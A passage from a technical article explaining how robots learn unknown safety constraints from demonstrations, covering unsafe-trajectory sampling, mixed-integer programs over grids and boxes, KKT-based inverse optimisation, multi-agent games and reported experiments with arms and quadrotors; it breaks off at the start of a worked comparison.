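$$\mathcal{T}(\xi^*)=\{\xi:\ c(\xi)<c(\xi^*),\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\quad a_t\in\mathcal{A},\quad s_0=s_{\text{start}},\quad s_T=s_{\text{goal}}\}.$$

Every trajectory in $\mathcal{T}(\xi^*)$ is physically possible, completes the task and has a lower cost than the demonstration, so it must enter the unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ at some step. The demonstrations cannot supply examples of violations, so *unsafe-trajectory sampling* generates trajectories in $\mathcal{T}(\xi^*)$ to use as examples, without anyone having to carry them out.

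Suppose an agent has to get from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ in exactly two steps, so that it chooses only one waypoint, $(x,y)$. Its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, a cost that Chou and colleagues used in several experiments:

$$c=x^2+y^2+(2-x)^2+y^2=2(x-1)^2+2y^2+2.$$

The cheapest waypoint is $(1,0)$, halfway along the straight line, but the demonstrator goes through $(1,1)$ at a cost of 4. The cheaper waypoints are those with $(x-1)^2+y^2<1$, which form a disc of radius 1 around $(1,0)$. The start and goal are safe, so the fault must lie with the waypoint, and the whole disc is unsafe. (The constraint applies only at the waypoints here, so a single step may jump across an unsafe region.)

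### Hit-and-run sampling

With one free waypoint, algebra is enough to find the disc, but longer paths are harder. Ten free waypoints in a plane have 20 coordinates, so each path is a point in a 20-dimensional space. Random guessing is impractical there because a 20-dimensional ball fills only about one part in 40 million of the cube that encloses it.

Chou and colleagues use *hit-and-run sampling*, a standard technique that moves around inside a set without leaving it:

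1. Start from the demonstration.
2. Pick a random direction $r$, which is a particular combination of changes to the whole trajectory.
3. Find how far the trajectory can move in that direction, forwards or backwards, before it stops being cheaper or breaks a known constraint.
4. Jump to a random point on that stretch, record the trajectory there, and repeat from step 2.

In the disc example, the first direction might be straight down from $(1,1)$. The line leaves the disc at $(1,-1)$, and the sampler might land at $(1,0.3)$. If the next direction is horizontal, the line leaves the disc at $x=1\pm\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$, so the sampler picks an $x$ between about 0.05 and 1.95. In the long run, the samples spread uniformly over the set.

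The difficulty of step 3 depends on the problem. The easiest case has linear dynamics, $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, and a quadratic cost. The set of cheaper trajectories is then an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of the disc, and the ends of each stretch are the two solutions for $\eta$ of the quadratic equation

$$c(\xi+\eta r)=c(\xi^*).$$

A random change to a trajectory would usually produce states that its actions could not lead to. Chou and colleagues therefore construct a matrix that replaces each state with the one that the previous state and action produce. Multiplying by it repeatedly turns any list of states and actions into a possible trajectory. The cost remains quadratic when this matrix is built into it, so the set is still an ellipsoid. They also add a large penalty for missing the goal and discard samples whose actions exceed the agent's limits.

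If the cost is convex (bowl-shaped) but not quadratic, each line still crosses the set in one unbroken stretch, and a numerical search finds the ends. In other problems, such as steering a car, the set can have holes and bends, so a line may cross it in several pieces. The sampler then tries a random step within a preset range. If the result is not in the set, the sampler shortens the range to that step and tries again. The samples still become uniform eventually, but the method needs many more of them.

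### From unsafe trajectories to unsafe cells

A cheaper trajectory must be unsafe somewhere, but the learner does not yet know where. The 2018 method divides the space into a grid and gives each cell $i$ a variable $O_i$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cells of }\xi^*_j}O_i=0\ \text{ for every demonstration } j,\qquad \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cells of }\xi_k}O_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every cheaper trajectory } k.$$

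The first condition requires every demonstrated cell to be safe, and the second requires every cheaper trajectory to contain at least one unsafe cell. Together they form an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, which standard software can solve.

For the van driver, the ten-minute direct route gives

$$O_{\text{approach}}+O_{\text{bridge}}+O_{\text{exit}}\ge 1.$$

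Later deliveries along the approach street and the exit street set $O_{\text{approach}}$ and $O_{\text{exit}}$ to 0, which forces $O_{\text{bridge}}$ to be 1.

Solving the program gives only one of the unsafe sets that fit the data. To check whether a cell is unsafe in all of them, the learner adds the requirement that the cell be safe and solves the program again. If no solution exists, the cell must be unsafe. Repeating this check for every unvisited cell avoids listing all the solutions, and the checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

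The method can prove that a cell is safe only if a demonstration passed through it, because marking an unvisited cell unsafe never contradicts either condition.

### Why short segments are more informative

If a cheaper trajectory passes through ten different cells, and the first and last are known to be safe, it rules out only the candidate unsafe sets that contain none of the other eight. If any combination of cells could be unsafe, that is one candidate in $2^8$, or 0.4%. A trajectory with only one cell in doubt rules out half the candidates.

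Chou and colleagues therefore vary only a short segment of the demonstration. If the new trajectory has a lower cost and only one of its states is not in the demonstration, that state must be unsafe, because all the others are known to be safe.

The sampler can work on a segment by itself if lowering that segment's cost always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. This is true of any cost that adds up over the steps, such as travel time, provided the new segment begins and ends in the same states as the old one. If a van saves two minutes between two junctions, it saves two minutes on the trip. Other costs may not work this way, since lowering the cost of one segment could raise the cost of later steps.

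But a segment can be too short to have a cheaper alternative. A straight line is already the shortest path, so an agent that minimises distance reveals no unsafe states along the straight stretches of its route. The learner must then vary a longer segment, which leaves more states that might be unsafe.

### The 5-by-5 grid

The 25-cell grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, which Chou and colleagues used to count candidate constraints, shows how much each demonstration adds. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the grid is small enough to list every shorter path, so no sampling is necessary. From the initial $2^{25}$, the number of candidates falls as follows:

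| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cells visited so far | 7 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Candidates left, using safe cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidates left, using shorter paths too | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Each newly visited cell halves the number of candidates, so the seven cells of the first demonstration reduce it from $2^{25}$ to $2^{18}$, or 262,144. The shorter paths then eliminate about 96% of those. The third and fourth demonstrations each visit two new cells and divide both counts by four. Marking two cells as safe would do that by itself, so only the first two demonstrations added information about which cells are unsafe.

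After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, and six of them are unsafe in every candidate. The other two, $a$ and $b$, are the pair that no shorter path can separate, so the program can only establish that

$$O_a+O_b\ge 1.$$

This allows three solutions, with $a$ unsafe, $b$ unsafe, or both.

The same problem affected a finer grid of about 1,600 cells, again with a U-shaped region. Near a long straight edge, every shorter path that enters the region passes through more than one unsafe state, so the method could not prove those cells unsafe. After Chou and colleagues added their preference for smooth shapes, the method recovered the whole shape without error from 11 demonstrations, but that preference is an extra assumption and does not guarantee a correct result.

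A grid can also cover the values of a feature, such as slope, instead of positions. In another test, a wheeled robot slips where the ground is too steep, and the learner is given the slope everywhere but not the limit. The method recovered the true limit of 0.05 from one demonstration. A single feature needs only about 30 cells, and the true limit lay exactly on a grid line, so the method only had to find the right line.

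Grids become unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. The finer grid had 40 divisions along each side. A robot hand's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so a constraint on them would need about 4 billion cells at the same resolution.

### Boxes with unknown edges

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the unsafe set with parameters instead of a grid. If the set is a box in six dimensions, the learner has to find only 12 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each dimension.

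Knowing the shape also lets the learner classify states that no trajectory visited. Suppose the unsafe set is a single interval $[l,u]$ on a line, demonstrations pass through positions 2 and 8, and a cheaper trajectory passes through 4 and 6. The interval must contain 4 or 6 but not 2 or 8, so it lies between 2 and 8. Positions 1 and 9 are therefore safe, although no demonstration went there. If other cheaper trajectories show that 4 and 6 are both unsafe, 5 must be unsafe too. A grid supports neither conclusion because it treats every cell separately.

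The program now looks for edges that leave every demonstrated state outside the box and put at least one state of every cheaper trajectory inside it. "At least one" is awkward for an optimiser, so each state $k_t$ on a cheaper trajectory gets a switch $z_t$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$l-M(1-z_t)\ \le\ k_t\ \le\ u+M(1-z_t),\qquad \sum_t z_t\ge 1,$$

where $M$ is a very large number. With $z_t=1$, the first condition requires $k_t$ to lie inside the interval. With $z_t=0$, it allows almost any value and so has no effect. At least one switch must be on, so at least one state must be inside. Demonstrated states need switches as well, because a state can be outside a box by being beyond any one of its faces. This is a *mixed-integer program*, since the edges can take any value but the switches must be whole numbers.

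To classify a state, the learner solves the program once with the state forced to be safe and once with it forced to be unsafe. If no consistent choice of edges makes the state safe, it is unsafe, and if none makes it unsafe, it is safe. If both versions have solutions, the state remains undecided. A planner needs regions, not just single points, so another program finds the largest cube around a point in which every state has the same guaranteed status.

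Real constraints often have more complicated shapes than a box. Chou and colleagues approximate these shapes with a union of boxes, starting with one and adding another whenever no arrangement of the current boxes fits the data. They tested this on a U-shaped region, which needs three boxes. After two demonstrations, two boxes fitted the data but covered some safe states. After the third, two boxes no longer fitted, so the program added another, which removed the error. With six demonstrations, it recovered the shape exactly.

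They also tried a diagonal "I", which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The program needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations, respectively, and the result was close to the true shape.

As the two-box stage shows, using the fewest boxes that fit can produce false conclusions. If the learner assumes one box and has identified two opposite corners as unsafe, it will classify everything between them as unsafe, even if the true region is two small boxes with a gap in the middle. Using more boxes than necessary avoids this error but leaves more states undecided. The learner cannot determine from the data how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may lie in an area the demonstrations don't cover.

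The extended version shows the benefit of the right parameterisation. Chou and colleagues returned to the U-shape from the finer grid and told the learner that the U consisted of three boxes. The learner then recovered the U exactly from six of the original 11 demonstrations, without any preference for smooth shapes. Sampling took 1.5 minutes instead of 11.5, and solving the program took 27 seconds instead of three minutes.

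The demonstrations in these tests were well chosen. When Chou and colleagues instead picked 35 starts and goals at random for the U-shape, many routes did not come near the unsafe region, so they produced few cheaper trajectories. The learner still found roughly the right shape but needed more demonstrations to cover the unsafe region.

### Arm, quadrotor and block-pushing experiments

Chou and colleagues then applied the method to three simulated robots, each with an unknown constraint in the shape of a single box:

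| Task | Dimensions of the unknown box | Demonstrations | Time to sample | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, computed demonstrations | 6 | 7 | 12.5 minutes | about 2 seconds |
| Robot arm, human demonstrations | 6 | 5 | 9 minutes | about 2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 3 | 2 | 8.5 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Pushing a block | 2 | 2 | 2 hours per demonstration | about 1 second |

The seven-jointed arm had to keep its hand within limits on position and tilt, as if carrying a full cup to someone without spilling it or coming too close. With seven computed demonstrations, the method correctly labeled every state it classified, and the limits it learned matched the true ones almost exactly. In the second test, a person moved a virtual arm using a headset and hand controllers. These movements were not quite optimal, so the method used only trajectories at least 10% cheaper than the demonstration.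 It overestimated the unsafe set, mainly in one angle, until the fifth demonstration covered that angle's extremes.

The quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, had 12 state variables and unknown limits on its three rates of rotation. Two demonstrations were enough to recover all the limits exactly.

In the third task, a robot arm pushed a block around a forbidden area of a table. The learner had no formula for how the block moves. The sampler generated random action sequences, ran them in a simulator and kept those that met the known constraints at a lower cost than the demonstration. Because a pushed block is hard to steer, the learner could not vary short segments, and each lower-cost trajectory contained many states that might have been unsafe. Modeling the forbidden area as a box compensated for this, and the method again made no classification errors, even though the two handmade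 demonstrations were not exactly optimal.

For comparison, Chou and colleagues trained neural networks on the same safe and unsafe trajectories to predict whether a state is safe. They trained ten networks for each task, each with different random starting values. The networks did about as well as the boxes on the diagonal "I", but they were less accurate on the arm and did poorly on the quadrotor and the block. One reason is that a network learns a single explanation of the data, whereas the integer program checks whether any explanation that fits the data gives a different answer. The networks also did not accurately learn that one unsafe state makes a whole trajectory unsafe.

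The comparison favoured the integer program in two ways. The program used the fact that the constraint was a box in all three robot tasks, while the networks were not given this information. The test states also came only from regions where the program had reached a definite answer, so the states it left undecided did not count against it. The experiments are good evidence for using a parameterisation when the constraint's shape is known, but weaker evidence that integer programming beats a neural network when the shape is unknown.

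### Where sampling becomes difficult

Sampling is slow when the dynamics leave an agent little freedom. In the 2018 experiments, sampling produced 300,000 lower-cost trajectories in 11.5 minutes for a point that could move in any direction. For a simple car model with constant speed and limited turning, it produced 10,000 in two hours, about 300 times fewer per minute. Few changes to the car's steering still get it to the goal at a lower cost, so the set of lower-cost trajectories is very thin and hit-and-run sampling can take only tiny steps. Chou and colleagues let sampled trajectories miss the goal by up to ten times the final tolerance, but kept only those that ended within the tolerance. If the dynamics allow only one way to get from the start to the goal, there are no alternatives to sample, so the demonstration can't be used to identify unsafe states.

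Large samples also make the mixed-integer program slower to solve. Every state on every cheaper trajectory adds a switch, so the number of switches grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, and solving time can grow much faster. For the arm, Chou and colleagues sampled 250,000 trajectories per segment but used only 500 of them to keep the program manageable. They listed learning with less sampling as a goal for future work.

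*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to a system that carries out written commands with a robot arm. The method simulates random inputs, treats those with a lower cost than the demonstration as violations, and fits a simple shape to them. It first learns the cost from separate demonstrations in which the forbidden region did not affect the best path. This removes the strong assumption that the cost is known in advance, but someone has to know which demonstrations the constraint affected. Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and use it to generate trajectories that are better than the demonstrated ones.

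The sampling method also requires the demonstration to be globally optimal. Suppose someone carries a tray around the left side of a table by the best route on that side, without noticing that the right side is shorter and also permitted. The sampler will find the shorter route, and the program will forbid at least one safe state on it. A learner that uses the KKT conditions would avoid this mistake because they compare the demonstration only with nearby trajectories.

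## How do the KKT conditions reveal a constraint?

If a demonstration is locally optimal, any small change that would improve its objective value must break a constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this as equations and inequalities. An engineer who knows the constraints can use these conditions to find the best trajectory. A constraint learner instead puts the demonstrated trajectory into the conditions and solves for the constraint.

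### The four conditions

Suppose the demonstrator minimises a cost $c(\xi)$ subject to equations $h_j(\xi)=0$ and inequalities $g_i(\xi)\le 0$. The equations cover the dynamics, the start and the goal. The inequalities cover limits, so "$x$ may not exceed $\theta$" becomes $x-\theta\le 0$. At a locally optimal trajectory, under standard regularity assumptions, there are numbers $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$, called *Lagrange multipliers*, that satisfy

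$$\begin{aligned}
&h_j(\xi)=0,\quad g_i(\xi)\le 0 &&\text{(primal feasibility)}\\
&\lambda_i\ge 0 &&\text{(non-negative multipliers)}\\
&\lambda_i\,g_i(\xi)=0 &&\text{(complementary slackness)}\\
&\nabla c(\xi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\xi)+\sum_j\nu_j\nabla h_j(\xi)=0 &&\text{(stationarity)}
\end{aligned}$$

Primal feasibility means that the trajectory obeys every constraint. The other three conditions can be pictured with a ball that has rolled downhill and come to rest against a fence, where height is the cost. Stationarity means that the fence pushes the ball back as hard as the slope pulls it down. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative because a fence can push the ball but not pull it. Complementary slackness means that a fence the ball does not touch exerts no force. The multipliers $\nu_j$ can have either sign because an equality constraint acts like a rail that can push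 the ball from either side. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2018) also interprets a multiplier as a force that keeps the solution from violating the corresponding constraint.

Every local optimum that meets the regularity assumptions satisfies the KKT conditions, but so do some trajectories that are not locally optimal. A learner that checks only these conditions may therefore keep a few constraints that a full test of local optimality would rule out.

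### An unknown limit on one variable

Suppose a demonstrator chooses a single number $x$ at a cost of $(x-3)^2$, subject to an unknown limit $x\le\theta$. Stationarity gives

$$2(x-3)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=2(3-x).$$

If the demonstrator chooses $x=1$, the multiplier is 4. Since it is not zero, complementary slackness requires $x-\theta=0$, so the limit is exactly 1. The multiplier also measures how quickly the demonstrator's cost would fall if the limit were raised. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would lower the cost from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, which is close to the multiplier's estimate of $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$.

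If the demonstrator chooses $x=3$, the multiplier is zero. Complementary slackness then holds for any limit, and primal feasibility shows only that $\theta$ is at least 3. The limit might be exactly 3, but the demonstrator would have chosen $x=3$ even without it.

If the person chose $x=4$, the multiplier for an upper limit would be −2, which the KKT conditions do not allow. No upper limit can explain why someone who wants to be at 3 would go past 3, but a lower limit at 4 can. The sign of the multiplier therefore shows which side of the boundary is forbidden.

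### Finding the state that touches the constraint

In a longer trajectory, the multipliers also show where the constraint acts. Suppose an agent crosses a room in four equal steps, starting and finishing at height 0, and chooses the heights $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ in between. Its cost is the sum of the squared changes in height. The demonstrated heights are 1, 2 and 1. The slope of the cost at each waypoint is

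$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial y_t}=2\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}-y_{t+1}),$$

which equals 0, 4 and 0. Only the middle waypoint needs a force to hold it up, so there must be an obstacle directly beneath it whose top is at height 2. The path behaves like an elastic band stretched over a peg, which bends only at the peg. Anything under the other two waypoints can be no higher than 1.

With unsafe-trajectory sampling, a learner would have to generate a path such as 1, 1.9, 1 to learn that the state just below the middle waypoint is unsafe. The KKT conditions give the same information from the demonstration alone, but they do not show how far down the obstacle extends. A thin shelf at height 2 explains the path as well as a solid block does, and only the stronger assumption of global optimality could rule out the shelf.

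The example leaves out the dynamics because the agent can choose any heights. But if a quadrotor dips even for an instant, its later speed and position change. The multipliers $\nu_j$ account for these effects by linking each state to the next, so stationarity applies to the whole trajectory.

Known constraints can hide unknown ones. If the learner's map already shows a table under the middle waypoint with its top at height 2, the table's multiplier term can balance the cost gradient by itself, and the demonstration provides no evidence of another constraint.

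### Solving for the constraint and the multipliers together

The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues applies this reasoning to constraints with many parameters. It treats the parameters $\theta$ and all the multipliers as unknowns and solves the problem

$$\text{find }\ \theta,\ \lambda^{1},\nu^{1},\dots,\lambda^{N},\nu^{N}\quad\text{such that the KKT conditions hold for every demonstration } \xi_1,\dots,\xi_N.$$

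Each demonstration has its own multipliers, but all demonstrations share one $\theta$. The demonstrated states and actions are data, so if the learner knows the cost and the dynamics, their gradients at those points are known numbers.

The difficulty is complementary slackness, which multiplies one unknown by another. For the limit in the one-variable example, it requires $\lambda(x-\theta)=0$. Solvers for linear problems cannot handle such a product, but it amounts to a choice. Either the multiplier is zero or the demonstration touches the limit. Two switches like those in the sampling program, $z_1$ and $z_2$, can express this choice with linear inequalities:

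$$0\le\lambda\le Mz_1,\qquad 0\le\theta-x\le Mz_2,\qquad z_1+z_2\le 1,$$

where $M$ is again very large. When $x=1$, stationarity sets $\lambda$ to 4, so $z_1$ must be 1. Then $z_2$ must be 0, which forces $\theta$ to equal 1. When $x=3$, $\lambda$ is zero, so $z_2$ can be 1 and $\theta$ can take any value from 3 upwards.

A box needs more switches. A waypoint above the box is safe because of the top face alone, so the other faces should not exert any force on it. The method gives each face $n$ a further switch $q_n$ for each state and requires at least one of these to be on. Complementary slackness then becomes

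$$z_{1,n}+z_{2,n}\le 2-q_n,$$

which has an effect only when $q_n=1$. The force from each face enters the stationarity condition multiplied by $q_n$, so a face whose switch is off contributes nothing.

This creates another product of unknowns, $q_n\lambda_n$, but one of them can only be 0 or 1. If $\lambda_n$ is at most $\overline{M}$, a new variable $r_n$ can replace the product exactly:

$$0\le r_n\le \overline{M}q_n,\qquad \lambda_n-\overline{M}(1-q_n)\le r_n\le\lambda_n.$$

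When $q_n=1$, these inequalities force $r_n=\lambda_n$, and when $q_n=0$, they force $r_n=0$. The result is another mixed-integer program, with only linear conditions.

The program has switches only for the demonstrated states, not for sampled trajectories, so its size grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. This makes it worth choosing demonstrations that touch the constraint.

The learner solves the program again to query another state, as in the 2019 sampling method. It also adds boxes as that method does, here whenever no arrangement of the current boxes satisfies the KKT conditions.

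### Which shapes can the program handle exactly?

Whether the program is exact depends on the gradient $\nabla g$ in the stationarity condition. For the top face of a box, $g=\theta-y$, and the gradient with respect to $y$ is −1 for every $\theta$, because changing $\theta$ moves the face without turning it. For an ellipse with unknown proportions, $g$ contains terms such as $\theta x^2$, whose gradient is $2\theta x$. The stationarity condition then contains $\lambda\cdot 2\theta x$, a product of two continuous unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\theta$, which linear inequalities cannot represent exactly.

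Chou and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| What is unknown | Example | Program | What the learner can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of flat faces | Boxes or unions of boxes | Exact | Parameters, the status of single states, and whole regions with a guaranteed status |
| A threshold on a known curved function | A region with a known formula and an unknown cut-off | Exact | Parameters and the status of single states |
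| Numbers that multiply the state | An ellipse with unknown proportions | Relaxed | The status of single states only |

In the third case, the method replaces the product of unknowns with a new variable that must be zero when the multiplier is zero. This replacement is exact at states away from the boundary, where the multiplier is zero. At a state that touches the boundary, the new variable no longer has to match the shape that $\theta$ describes. The relaxed program therefore accepts more constraints than it should, which can leave more states undecided but does not lead to false conclusions.

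In one simulated test, the relaxation did not reduce accuracy. A robot arm carrying a heavy object had to keep its hand outside an elliptical cylinder around some glassware, and after two demonstrations the relaxed program could classify every state correctly. Each query took 0.073 seconds on average. A motion planner that used these queries to check for violations found two new safe trajectories, one in two minutes and the other in six.

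In the second case, Chou and colleagues used a fourth-degree polynomial with one unknown threshold to define a strongly curved region. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the region completely.

### Arm and quadrotor experiments

Chou and colleagues compared the KKT method with their own 2019 sampling method on two harder tasks. In the first, a simulated seven-jointed arm served drinks at a bar without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer. The learner had to find 15 numbers: three for the bar top, two for the drinks cabinet, six for the limits on how the hand could tilt and turn, and four for the customer's personal space.

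A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality. They were not quite optimal, so the program minimised the error in the KKT conditions instead of requiring it to be zero. The program recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely. It took 17.2 seconds to solve, and each later query took another 12 to 16 seconds.

The sampling method learned the limits on the hand's orientation fairly well but did not discover that the bar top and cabinet were unsafe. The whole arm had to avoid the furniture, not just the hand, so the learner checked 18 points along the arm at every step. This made the sampling program 18 times as large and limited how many trajectories with lower objective values it could use. Some of those trajectories were safe, because the human demonstrations were not optimal, and treating them as violations reduced accuracy.

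In the second task, a quadrotor carried a delicate load between buildings. The 23 unknown numbers described two buildings (ten numbers), limits on the quadrotor's orientation and rates of rotation (six each) and a limit on its control inputs (one). The learner received six computed demonstrations. It started with a single box-shaped building and added a second when one could not explain the demonstrations. Solving the program with all six demonstrations took 19.4 seconds, and each later query took between 27 and 43 seconds.

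The two methods did about equally well on some of the simpler limits, such as the safe range of rotation rates. The sampling method did much worse on the buildings and on unsafe sets in general, even though it had the exact cost and the KKT method had only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each cost weight.

The dynamics explain part of this difference. A quadrotor has momentum, so it is hard to generate a trajectory with a lower objective value in which only one state might violate a constraint. Having many unknown constraints makes this worse, because the trajectory might have hit a building, tilted too far or turned too fast. The sampling program could attribute the violation to a different constraint as the sample changed, and its accuracy fluctuated. The same method had succeeded in the 2019 quadrotor test, where only the rates of rotation had unknown limits.

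These results are good evidence that the KKT method scales better than the sampling method when many constraints are unknown and the dynamics are complicated. But the KKT method needs a formula for the dynamics, while the sampling method can work with a simulator. Both methods were also given the basic shape of every constraint, so the experiments do not show how either would perform with a poorly chosen shape.

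### From learning costs to learning constraints

Researchers first used the KKT conditions in this reverse direction to learn costs, with the constraints already known. Englert and Toussaint's *Inverse KKT* learns costs for robot tasks that involve contact, such as sliding a box or opening a door. It represents contact as a known constraint, because a cost on the distance between hand and handle would not guarantee that the distance becomes exactly zero. It then learns the weights $w$ on a list of possible cost terms.

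Known constraints make the problem much easier. The learner can see which constraints the demonstration touches and use a formula to eliminate the multipliers. The remaining error in stationarity is a quadratic function of the weights, so the method solves

$$\min_w\ w^{\top}\Lambda w\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i\ge 1,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ comes from the demonstrations. The final condition prevents the learner from setting every weight to zero. If nothing had a cost, every trajectory would be optimal and the KKT conditions would hold trivially.

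Englert and Toussaint also describe a link with the maximum-entropy approach. Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun had approximated the maximum-entropy model near each demonstration, which leads to minimising

$$\nabla c^{\top}(\nabla^2c)^{-1}\nabla c-\ln\left|\nabla^2c\right|.$$

The first term is small when the slope of the cost is small, as the stationarity condition requires when there are no constraints. The second term favours costs that curve steeply upwards around the demonstration, which make nearby alternatives less probable. The KKT conditions have no counterpart to it because they do not rank the alternatives.

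Menner and colleagues went further and learned costs and constraints together. Their method first computes the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded state and action. Each flat face of the hull is a candidate limit. Since these candidates are fixed, complementary slackness no longer multiplies two unknowns, and the problem stays convex if the cost is linear in its parameters. The method adds up each candidate's multipliers over time,

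$$\Lambda_j=\sum_t\lambda_{t,j},$$

and keeps the candidates whose total reaches a threshold.

Menner and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum whose motor could apply at most 5 newton-metres of torque in either direction. They tested two-second segments of the motion. In those that began within the first 0.96 seconds, the motor reached its upper limit. The candidate limit had a positive multiplier, and the method correctly identified it. In later segments, the largest torque was below 5, so the candidate limit was too strict. The data still touched it, because the hull always touches the data, but its multiplier was zero and the method rejected it. The motor never reached its limit in the opposite direction, so the method could learn nothing about that limit.

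When Menner and colleagues left out the candidate limits, the learner inferred the wrong cost weights from the early segments because it had to treat the effect of the torque limit as a preference. The opposite error is to infer that a bridge is closed when someone prefers a scenic route.

Menner and colleagues then had three people hold one end of a jointed object while a robot moved the other. A model with constraints on shoulder movement predicted each person's movements with low error, and including constraints improved the predictions. The method can learn from a short segment of movement because it treats the segment's endpoints as fixed, so the researchers could use the parts where people were carrying out a planned movement and exclude those where they were reacting to something unexpected.

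A convex hull cannot represent an obstacle in the middle of a room, because the obstacle is inside the hull if one demonstration passes to its left and another to its right. The 2020 method can handle this case because it describes the unsafe set as a union of boxes. It also searches a continuous range of parameters instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates.

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) handles the multiplication of unknowns differently. It considers linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and flat limits whose position and orientation are both unknown. If the learner knew which states touched a limit, it could often find the limit directly, just as two points determine a line. Without that information, the method starts from a random limit and finds the multipliers that fit it best. It then fixes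 those multipliers, finds the best limit for them, and repeats. Each step is a least-squares problem, which is usually much easier to solve than a mixed-integer program.

When the number of limits is unknown, the method adds one at a time until another barely reduces the error in the KKT conditions. This resembles Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm, but uses the KKT error as the score instead of the likelihood. The alternating search can settle on a poor solution, so Papadimitriou and Li suggest running it from several random starts.

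Papadimitriou and Li compared the alternating method with the 2020 method on a two-dimensional task with two limits and ten demonstrations. The 2020 method found safe rectangles around the trajectories but missed most of the safe region further away. The alternating method recovered most of that region and wrongly marked a similar share of the unsafe region as safe. But the methods estimate different things, since the 2020 method gives a conservative estimate and the alternating method gives a single best fit. Papadimitriou and Li also queried the 2020 method at only ten points, which limited how much of the safe region it could cover.

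In 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed the need for a formula for the dynamics. They trained a neural network to predict the next state from one expert trajectory, then used its gradients in the KKT conditions to find a single unknown number. They recovered a position limit of −2.98 for the simulated half-cheetah, whose true limit was −3, and the exact size of an obstacle that a quadcopter had to avoid. Their estimate for the ant, which had the same true limit as the half-cheetah, was less accurate at −2.05, probably because the ant's demonstrations satisfied the KKT conditions less closely.

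### Several agents at once

When several robots share a space, each one's best route depends on where the others go. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) extends the 2020 method to this case. It assumes that the demonstrations are *local Nash equilibria*, meaning that no agent could lower its own cost by making a small permitted change to its trajectory while the others kept to theirs. Each agent then has its own KKT conditions, which involve changes only to that agent's trajectory.

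Suppose two robots at positions $a$ and $b$ on a line minimize $a^2$ and $b^2$, respectively, but must stay at least an unknown distance $\theta$ apart. They stop at $a=-1$ and $b=1$. Stationarity gives $2a+\lambda_A=0$ for the left robot and $2b-\lambda_B=0$ for the right, so both multipliers are 2. Because the multipliers are positive, the constraint is active, and $\theta$ must equal the distance between the robots, which is 2. The full method puts the KKT conditions for every agent and every demonstration into one mixed-integer program.

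In simulations, Zhang and colleagues recovered rules about avoiding collisions, staying close together and keeping another agent in sight. They had generated the demonstrations by solving the KKT conditions with the true constraint, so the data fitted the learner's assumptions by design. The time needed to solve the program depended on the number of agents and the shape of the region that each had to keep clear:

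| Agents | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical region | 0.03 s | – | 0.16 s | 0.22 s | 2.87 s | 6.24 s |
| Box-shaped region | 0.06 s | 0.59 s | 5.37 s | – | – | – |

Boxes take longer because two agents can avoid each other by passing on any side of the box, and the program needs switches for each possibility.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the single-agent method from 2020 on three simulated quadcopters. They used it to learn the constraint of one quadcopter, treating the other two as moving obstacles with no constraints of their own. The method failed to recover the constraint and wrongly classified the demonstrations as suboptimal, with a stationarity error of 1.8 instead of zero. The multi-agent method recovered the constraint exactly.

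In tests with two real wheeled robots, the robots' movements were not quite optimal, which made the estimate of a box-shaped region less accurate. The planner still produced safe trajectories because it allowed for the remaining uncertainty instead of relying on a single estimate.

A final comparison tested a learned constraint against a learned penalty. The penalty rose as two agents approached each other, and the learner had to find its weight. Across 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, plans based on the penalty broke the true distance limit 36% of the time, while plans based on the learned constraint never did. The penalty becomes infinite only when two agents are in the same place, so at any other distance a smoother route can outweigh it. The penalty method was slightly faster, averaging 69 milliseconds against 99.

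## What do the two approaches conclude from the same demonstrations?

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by three separate routes, with lengths 2, 3 and 4. Any of them may be closed without affecting the others, and the reward is minus the length. With $\beta=1$, each open route has a weight of $e^{-\text{length}}$, which gives these probabilities:

| Route | Length | Weight | All open | Short closed | Short and middle closed |
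|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.1353 | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 3 | 0.0498 | 24.5% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Long | 4 | 0.0183 | 9.0% | 26.9% | 100% |

This example is small enough to work through by hand with both Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm, using their threshold of 0.1, and the exact optimality conditions from Chou and colleagues' 2018 method.

### One demonstration of the long route

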